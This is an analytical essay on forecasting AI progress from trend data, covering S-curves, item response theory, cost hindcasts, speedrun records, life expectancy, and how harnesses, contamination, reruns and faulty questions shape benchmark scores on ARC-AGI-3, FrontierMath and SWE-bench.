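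The gamma distribution is the only one that gives exactly this power law, but the average also soon approaches a power law when speeds follow a uniform distribution starting at zero or half of a normal distribution. The same mathematics applies to one person learning many items of varying difficulty. A benchmark record could combine both effects, since many teams work on questions that differ in difficulty. A power law in the record would therefore be little evidence of how any one team learns.

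*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) looks at individual learners and describes the power law as an artifact of averaging. It finds that a delayed exponential curve fits best in a clear majority of the types of experiment it examined. On such a curve, the fastest improvement comes after a slower start, so extrapolating from the start alone would underestimate later progress. The learning-curve objection warns of the opposite error, overestimating it.

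These curves support the claim that gains from practice shrink with experience, but the gains need not shrink over time. If each doubling of a community's experience cuts errors by 20%, and its experience doubles every year, errors fall by 20% every year and the trend does not slow. It slows only when growth in experience slows. A critic of an AI forecast must therefore show that growth in attempts, money or people is about to slow, not just that developers are still learning.

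### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Critics who accept that progress is steep now often predict that it will follow an S-curve. The difficulty is that the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. With ceiling C, growth rate k and inflection point t₀, the curve well before t₀ is approximately

y ≈ C·e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

The ceiling C and the inflection point t₀ affect the early curve almost entirely through the combination C·e^(−kt₀). A ceiling ten times higher gives almost the same early curve if the inflection point comes (ln 10)/k later, which is 2.3 years when the growth rate k is 1 per year.

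The table compares two curves with k = 1, one with a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point at year 10, the other with a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point at year 12.3. The last column is an exponential curve with no ceiling. The quantity could be the length of task that an AI system can complete, but it cannot be a percentage score.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
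| 3 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| 7 | 4.74 | 4.97 | 4.98 |
| 8 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 12 | 88 | 426 | 739 |
| 15 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

The two logistic curves differ by less than 1% at year 5, but at year 15 one is more than nine times as high as the other. A forecaster whose measurements were accurate to within 5% could not tell them apart until after year 7, when the lower curve is only three years from its inflection point.

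On a logistic curve, a quantity y with ceiling C grows at a relative rate of k × (1 − y/C), where k is the rate it would have with no ceiling. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be without one, and at 10% it is 10% slower. Detecting the ceiling this early means measuring a change that small in the growth rate, and the noise in most record series is probably larger.

A smooth early trend therefore cannot justify a forecast of continued growth or a date for the plateau. To choose between the curves, a forecaster needs information from outside the series, such as a physical limit or a constraint on spending. Even a visible slowdown may not mean that long-term growth is ending, because a long trend can consist of several S-curves in succession.

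The unknown ceiling matters only when extrapolating forward. Before year 5, the three curves stay within about 1% of one another, so extending any of them backward gives nearly the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the error has another cause, such as people having only just started to learn the event.

### Steady progress on a test with a maximum score

A percentage score has a known ceiling, which bends the record series even when ability grows at a constant rate.

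Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes how. It places ability and difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest version, the chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between them:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

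In the next example, every question on a test has difficulty 3, and the ability of successive AI systems starts at zero and grows by one unit a year. The table gives their scores and two straight lines that a forecaster might draw.

| Year | Actual score | Line through years 0 and 1 | Line through years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | −19% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% | 27% |
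| 3 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 88% | 41% | 96% |
| 6 | 95% | 48% | 119% |

The line from the first two scores is 47 points too low by year 6. The line from the middle of the series is 24 points too high by then, and it gives an impossible negative score for year 0. The systems improved by the same amount every year, but someone watching only the scores might conclude that they made a breakthrough around year 2 and stalled around year 5.

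A maximum score can also cause the opposite of the error that the learning-curve objection predicts. On a hard test where scores start low, the early slope may be far too shallow, so extending it would underestimate later scores rather than overestimate them.

The mix of questions matters as much as the ceiling. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 1 and half have difficulty 5, which keeps the average at 3. The same systems then score 14, 26, 39, 50, 61, 74 and 86%, which is almost a straight line. A line through the first two scores predicts year 6 to within half a point. The same progress looks like an S-curve on one test and steady on the other only because the designers chose different questions.

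A forecaster can remove the bend by converting each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On the test where every question has difficulty 3, this turns the scores into −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. The conversion is less reliable near the extremes. With 100 questions, random error in this example equals about a fifth of a year's progress at a score of 50%, and almost half a year's at 95%. Mistakes in the answer key distort the converted scores more. If 5% of the answers marked as correct are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%, and the converted scores stop rising however much ability improves.

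Item response theory can also connect tests that were never meant to be compared. Suppose the questions within each test are equally difficult. If a system scores 73% on one test and 27% on another, the second test is two units harder. A later system that scores 50% on the harder test must then be one unit more able than the first system, even if it never took the easier test. With many systems and tests, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Researchers can then continue a trend after individual tests saturate, if enough systems have taken more than one test.

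On the resulting scale, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, but equal steps may not require equal effort or have equal practical value. A trend that is straight on one scale may also curve on another, as can happen when the mile record is converted from seconds to speed.

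## Tests on other technologies and on record-setting contests

A single failed forecast is weak evidence about trend extrapolation, because critics and defenders can each pick the cases that suit them. Several groups of researchers have therefore run hindcasts on many series at once. The largest tests use production costs, and in most of them trends continued, with errors that grew in a fairly predictable way. Contests show more clearly how gains shrink as people learn, especially one to train a small language model, where participants documented each improvement.

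### Production costs of 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They ran hindcasts from each past date to compare six rules:

| Rule | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's Law | The date |
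| Wright's Law | Total output so far |
| Lagged Wright's Law | Total output up to a year earlier |
| Goddard | This year's output |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total output and this year's output |
| Nordhaus | Total output and the date |

Moore's Law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Here it means that the cost of any product falls exponentially with time.

Wright's Law gave the best forecasts, and those from Moore's Law were nearly as good. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, while Moore's Law and the Sinclair rule did somewhat worse over long ones. The Nordhaus rule, the only one meant to separate learning from the passage of time, fitted past data well, but Nagy and colleagues dropped it because its errors on later data were so large and erratic.

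The choice of technology made about ten times as much difference as the choice of rule.

Nagy and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of double the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half. The square root of this error was already large for short forecasts and grew in a straight line, by about 2.5% for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

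Wright's Law and Moore's Law gave close results for a reason that the economist Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. If total output grows exponentially, both laws predict the same steady yearly fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues found that total output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors also usually have the same sign and a similar size.

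Nagy and colleagues could not test what happens to costs when a technology's output stops growing exponentially, because they had too few examples. This case matters most to a critic who expects investment in AI to level off.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the errors. They treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

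y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + a random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change. A shock in one year carries over into all later years, unlike in a fitted straight line. Each forecast started from the latest cost and extended the average yearly change over the recent past. Such forecasts cannot start from the wrong level, as Whipp and Ward's marathon lines did, but their slope can still be misleading.

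Let m be the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, which is one fewer than the number of years of data, and let h be the number of years ahead. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The h²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and it is larger than h for forecasts more than m years ahead. The factor in front allows for uncertainty about K and matters only for short series.

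The table shows the square root of this formula, in multiples of K, for a six-year series (m = 5) and a thirty-year series (m = 29).

| Years ahead | Typical error, 6 years of data | Typical error, 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

At ten years, the squared error is 60 for the shorter series and 14.5 for the longer one, a ratio of about four. For solar modules, the logarithm of cost fell by about 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15. The expected fall over ten years is 1.0, or a 63% drop in cost. The typical error in that forecast is 0.57 with thirty years of data. With six years it is 1.16, which is more than the predicted fall.

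Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the hindcast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This was because shocks tended to persist, so an unusually good year was often followed by another. The formula matched the data well after they allowed for this persistence.

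Forecast errors also kept shrinking as each forecast used more years of data, up to 17 years, the longest period reported in detail. This counts against a strong form of the learning-curve objection. If older data mostly reflected an early phase that had since ended, forecasters would have done better by leaving it out.

But few of these series cover the beginning of a technology. Engineers first put solar cells to practical use in 1958, for example, while the solar series starts around 1980. The tests therefore provide more evidence about established technologies than about the first few years of a new one.

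The selection of technologies also favours extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have excluded these technologies, because the significance test depends partly on data from later years.

More than eleven years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this. Other tests have found faster progress than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of expert forecasts, Moore's Law and Wright's Law for six energy technologies. All three methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

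### Trends that flatten with distance

A forecaster who expects a trend to fade, but does not know when, can use a damped trend. It starts with the current slope and reduces it by a fixed percentage at each step. If the current slope is b, the predicted change after h steps is

b × (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.9 and a slope of one unit a year, the forecast rises by 3.7 units in five years, 5.9 in ten and 7.9 in twenty, and never by more than 9. An undamped line would rise by 5, 10 and 20.

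Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on the 1,001 series of an earlier forecasting competition and found that it improved accuracy, particularly for forecasts further ahead. The method also did well against far more complicated ones in a later competition with 3,003 series, which Makridakis and Hibon described in *The M3-Competition* (2000).

Damping applies the forward half of the learning-curve objection, the claim that the slope will fall, without requiring the forecaster to explain why. The forecasting competitions therefore give that claim some general support, but they mostly used business and economic series and looked no more than 18 steps ahead. Damping would have made the forecasts for the six energy technologies worse, because the undamped forecasts were already too cautious. It is a sensible default when the forecaster knows nothing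 else about a series, but its success in the competitions is weak evidence that any particular trend will slow.

### Speedruns and machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla chose to study video-game speedruns because speedruns, unlike production costs, have contestants trying to beat a record, and enough records to reveal a pattern. Their data cover 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records.

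They found that improvements shrink according to a power law. After n records, the typical size of the next improvement, as a proportion of the current time, is roughly

A·n^β

The exponent β averaged −0.93 over the first fifty records, so each doubling of the number of records cuts the next improvement almost in half. If β were below −1, the times would level off at a positive limit, while above −1 they would keep falling towards zero. The estimates are too close to −1 to show which happens in a typical game.

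The waits between records stayed about the same or lengthened slowly. The theory of records implies that they would grow exponentially if ability were constant and the number of attempts steady, so luck alone does not explain the pattern.

To test the power law, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the sizes of the remaining 1,481 improvements. Its average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement. That baseline is easy to beat because every item in the test was an improvement. In a harder test, they forecast what the record would be eight weeks later, whether or not anyone had broken it. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, the power law reduced the error from 3.99% to 3.17%.

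The power law describes the usual decline but not sudden changes. Progress in a few games went from slow to fast, and Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model such changes.

The researchers next applied the method to 435 machine-learning benchmarks with 1,552 improvements, from a public list copied in November 2021. They converted the error rates to logits, which removes the bend caused by a maximum score. For the 254 benchmarks with enough data, they held back the last improvement and predicted its size from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

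Gains diminished on these benchmarks, but more slowly than in the games. With an exponent of about −0.57, each doubling of the number of records shrinks the next improvement by about a third. Erdil and Sevilla took this as a sign that the benchmarks were still far from saturation. They also estimated that about one record in fifty would be an improvement ten times as large as recent ones.

Their data could not distinguish a power law from an exponential decline, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage. The exponential had an average error of 10.8%, almost the same as the power law. Under the exponential, all future improvements add up to a finite total on the logit scale, so progress eventually stops, whereas under the power law with this exponent the total has no limit. The longest benchmark series had only 13 improvements, and the average series used in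 the fit had fewer than four. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the work, accepts that the evidence for a power law in benchmarks is not definitive.

The benchmark test was also weaker than the eight-week test on games, because every held-back item was again an improvement. Both curves plot progress against the number of records rather than the date, so neither gives a yearly trend on its own.

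### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Contestants all use the same eight computer chips and the same text, but they can change almost anything else, including the model's design and the training procedure. They publish their code, so others can see what people learned at each step.

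| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new method for adjusting the model during training |
| 8 November 2024 | 7.8 min | Less precise numbers in some calculations |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | A new software library for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another |
| January 2025 | 3.0 min | Several smaller changes |
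| March 2026 | 1.4 min | The 77th record |

The first twenty records reduced the time by a factor of 15 in less than eight months, halving it about every two months. The next 57 records took fourteen months and reduced the time by a factor of only 2.1. The record in March 2026 was 86 seconds, whereas continuing the early trend would have given one or two seconds.

A power law would have done much better. It gives about 53 seconds after 77 records if it has the exponent that Erdil and Sevilla found in video games and is scaled to match the first nineteen improvements. That is still too fast, and the forecaster would also have needed to know how many records people would set by then.

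The sources of the early gains fit the learning-curve objection closely, because contestants quickly used up a stock of existing knowledge and then had to find new ideas themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified each change with the help of an AI coding tool. Most of the first twenty records came from importing or adapting known techniques. Only one, Muon, came from an invention, compared with 33% of the later records. Over the whole series, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times.

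This contest's early results are also almost useless for estimating how fast training improved before the contest began. If training time had halved every two months over the previous five years, training would have become about a billion times faster. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original version of the model in 2019. The contest accounts for a factor of 31, which leaves a factor of about 23 for the earlier years. A second estimate, based on cost, gives a total factor of only about 75, so the earlier progress may have been even slower.

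But the record kept improving after the slowdown. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had thought the contest was saturated after the 15-fold gain, and acknowledged that it was not. The post lists sixteen changes, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. Small gains continued after that. *Aster* (2026), for example, describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. When The Decoder published *METR introduces a new metric*, the series had 82 documented steps and training was 33 times faster than at the start.

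The contest is unusually favourable to the objection. It started from a plain copy of an old model, and contestants could apply years of published research. The hardware, data and target never changed, so nearly all the progress had to come from human ideas, whereas on an ordinary AI benchmark better models also raise the scores.

### Record life expectancy

Life expectancy is the best-known case of a record that kept rising in a straight line past predicted ceilings. The record is the average lifespan in the country where people live longest. Because it averages over a whole population, it depends much less on luck than an athletic record does.

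In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) traced the highest national life expectancy for women from 1840, when Sweden held the record at a little over 45 years, to 2000, when Japan held it at almost 85. The record rose by nearly three months a year throughout, and a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation.

Experts had repeatedly expected life expectancy to stop rising. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that limit, but he had no data for them. Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy passed such limits five years after publication on average. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85, and Japanese women passed that mark in 2002.

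The causes of the gains changed while the line stayed straight. In the early decades, people lived longer mainly because fewer children and young adults died of infections. After about 1950, longer survival at older ages mattered more. A critic in 1930 could have correctly predicted that the gains from preventing child deaths would run out and still been wrong about the total, because gains at older ages replaced them.

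The record has since risen more slowly than the line implied. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by about 2.9 years between 2000 and 2019, to 87.4, before the pandemic could have had any effect. Extending the line from the 2000 figure gives a rise of 4.6 years, to about 89. Hong Kong, which some demographers count separately, was higher than Japan at about 88, but still below the line.

Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024) and found that life expectancy gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, studied people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to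 1938, but they forecast gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year from 1939 to 2000. Many people born in the later period are still alive, so the result depends partly on forecasts of how long they will live. But more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five. These deaths are now so rare in these countries that preventing the rest would add little to the average.

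## Single AI benchmarks: what the early gains consist of

When a new AI test appears, people learn how to run models on it, much as athletes learn a new event. They can raise the score without a generally better model by improving the harness, finding better settings, training a model for that kind of question or repairing faulty questions. Better models also raise the score, and they account for a large part of the gains on ARC-AGI-3, where the evidence is most detailed. But early scores on new AI tests often start near zero and climb steeply only later, which is the opposite of the shape the learning-curve objection predicts.

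### Three score histories

ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles without instructions. The system must discover the goal and the rules by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The table shows the record over time in the foundation's Standard harness, a minimal interface meant to be the same for every developer's models.

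| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% |

The November score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rise looks more abrupt in the foundation's own list, *Results*, which gives 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. That score comes from a different harness, so a chart of the whole column would combine two separate series.

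FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

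SWE-bench uses real bug reports from open-source software. A system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* and found that the best model solved 2.0% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had checked, and reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. OpenAI stopped treating the test as a useful measure of coding ability in February 2026, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

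### One model in different harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

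| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores most often quoted for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

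After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) had already explained why memory matters so much in this test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest ones once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

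This was a company's test of its own model, though ARC Prize's later runs with Astra suggest the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But there was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, even the Standard series does not test every developer's models under equal conditions.

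OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so Sol's gain did not depend on tricks specific to this test. But like the early gains in a new sport, it can happen only once, because a tester who already preserves the model's reasoning cannot gain another 25 points by doing so.

Other harnesses had larger effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, but Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If these results hold on games the harness makers had never seen, most of the difference between Opus 5's official score and a perfect one came from the harness.

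The effect of a harness can vary greatly from one game to another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was available at launch. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that the harness's makers had designed around a few public games. In another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness. A harness can evidently help a model use abilities it already has, but it cannot always make up for missing ones.

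On SWE-bench, researchers greatly improved an old model's results across a whole set of tasks by changing its harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller version of the test with an early harness, which only retrieved relevant files for it, and 28.3% with a later one. This comparison is close to the test of premise 2 set out at the start, and it supports the premise. Much of the early progress on SWE-bench came from people learning how to let a model search, edit and check code.

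A small robotics experiment found a similar effect outside puzzles and programming. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with modified ones, while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. If the controls made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

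### Different models in one harness

The reverse comparison keeps the harness and changes the model. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% eight weeks later. TNW calls this the like-for-like comparison and admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 55-point gain is evidence against the view that early progress is only learning how to run the test.

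ARC Prize also looked for signs of better reasoning in the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logic, because the model translated puzzles into algebraic notation and solved five that no model had solved before. Astra went further and developed its own shorthand for tracking objects and plans. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

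The harness's share of the gain depends on which change is counted first. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching the harness adds 37. Switching the harness first adds about 25 points, judging by OpenAI's test on the public games, which leaves more than 60 for the new model. The better model accounts for most of this gain in either order. But for Opus 5, a new harness appears to have added 70 points with no change of model.

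A strong harness can hide differences between models. Faisal reports that in the Standard harness, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%. With their developers' own memory features, all three scored at least 97%, and GPT-6.2 Astra moved ahead of Fable 5.2. Records from the strongest harness would suggest that progress had almost stopped, even though scores in the Standard harness could still rise.

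The most informative rerun would test a model from March 2026 in a late-2026 harness on all the hidden games. Open competitions give some indirect evidence. In June, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize (2026)'s first ARC-AGI-3 milestone with a small open model that played by writing and running code. Its winning entry at the end of the year scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness. The two scores come from different contests, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but good software clearly let a team with far fewer resources reach a high score.

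### Settings and repeated runs

Elicitation can affect scores a lot even within one harness. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting alone, and low effort did worse than none. A tester who tried only one setting could have understated the model's ability by 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, the range was only about three points, so better elicitation may add little once the harness is good.

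Developers can also repeat a test and publish the best result, which Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call "benchmaxxing". TNW reports that OpenAI changed several scores after publishing its launch post for Astra. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure used a level of reasoning that OpenAI did not sell. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and an outside specialist noted that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch.

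Random variation alone can raise a record. If repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of three points, the best of six runs will on average be almost four points above the model's typical score. That would matter little for a jump from 8% to 63%, but it could account for a two-point improvement on the previous record.

### Training for the test and leaked answers

Sustained preparation can raise benchmark scores, as the older ARC tests show. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years. A 2024 competition with a $600,000 prize then drew more than 1,430 teams, and the best entry under its computing limits reached 55.5%. The 2025 winners trained their models on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of contamination, in which test material, or something very close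 to it, enters a model's training data.

Training on similar puzzles may teach a skill that is useful elsewhere, and it is not necessarily cheating. But the score then overstates how well the model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They are also close on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7% and 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44%. Preparation for the older tests could explain this, though the newest test also demands different skills and the list mixes results from different harnesses.

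New questions of matched difficulty are a better way to separate preparation from ability. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand new questions to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Many of the strongest models did almost as well on both sets, so contamination explained only a small part of the high scores.

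On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones in the official harness. The hidden games may be harder, so this gap does not show that Sol had trained on the public ones.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The tasks and their solutions come from public code, so developers would have to filter them out of the training data to prevent this leakage.

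### Repairing faulty questions

Correcting a test can raise scores without any change to the model or harness. In 2024, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% when OpenAI tested it on the Verified subset with the same harness. The subset contained fewer very hard tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the developers had removed tasks that nobody could pass. A chart that joined the two versions would wrongly show a 17-point improvement in the model.

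Errors remained even after that check. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered the 138 Verified tasks that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that wrote correct code for every task, without knowing what the faulty tests expected, might therefore score about 84%. Anthropic had already reported 80.9% in November 2025, so a slowdown after that date would be weak evidence about whether coding ability was still improving.

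The FrontierMath repair was larger. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. But errors of this kind could not have lowered early scores by much. If 42% of questions were impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% on the whole test would have solved fewer than 9% of the valid ones. Faulty questions mainly distort scores near the top, so repairs cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

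### Why points gained are not equal steps

A gain of ten points means different things on different tests, and at different places on the same test. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give the best scores on three tests for roughly the same year:

| Test | Start of 2025 | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% |
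| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | about 85% |

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, shows the smallest gain in points but the largest relative drop in wrong answers. The share of wrong answers fell by 40%, compared with about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from more than 100 fields.

The size of a gain also depends on the mix of questions. If a fifth of a test's questions require the same technique, a model that masters it gains 20 points at once, but the same improvement would hardly show if the test had only a few such questions. A sudden jump may therefore reflect either a better model or a cluster of similar questions, and researchers can tell which only by examining the individual answers.

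On ARC-AGI-3, a model that finishes a game loses credit if it used too many actions, so the score is not a count of right answers. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Sol's 13.3% was therefore more than a quarter of the average tester's estimated score, not 13% of human performance.

### Tests built to defeat current models

Few people would publish a benchmark that existing models could already pass. *ARC Prize 2025* describes every ARC test as aiming to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the designers make each new version in response to what models achieved on the last. Low scores at launch therefore partly reflect how designers choose questions, and are weak evidence of the models' general ability.

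This selection can produce apparent progress by itself. Suppose designers have 1,000 candidate questions and two equally able models, A and B. Each model solves 600 questions, including 500 that both solve. The designers test A and keep only the 400 questions it fails. A now scores 0%, while B solves 100 and scores 25%. If B comes out a month after A, its score looks like a large improvement, even though the two models are equally able.

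Luck adds to the effect. If a model answers some questions correctly only half the time, it will fail some of them during selection and pass them later, so even model A would probably score above zero on a second run. Both effects are largest soon after launch and make the early slope too steep. They are unlikely to explain much of a rise to 80% or 90%, because reaching those scores requires solving most of the questions that earlier models failed.

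Selection also makes it unsafe to extend a curve backward. If a test consists of questions that the models of 2025 could not answer, the models of 2023 will probably score near zero too, so predicting those scores correctly is not real evidence for the curve. Models may still have improved between 2023 and 2025, but the designers removed the questions that would have shown it.

### Do scores rise fast and then slow?

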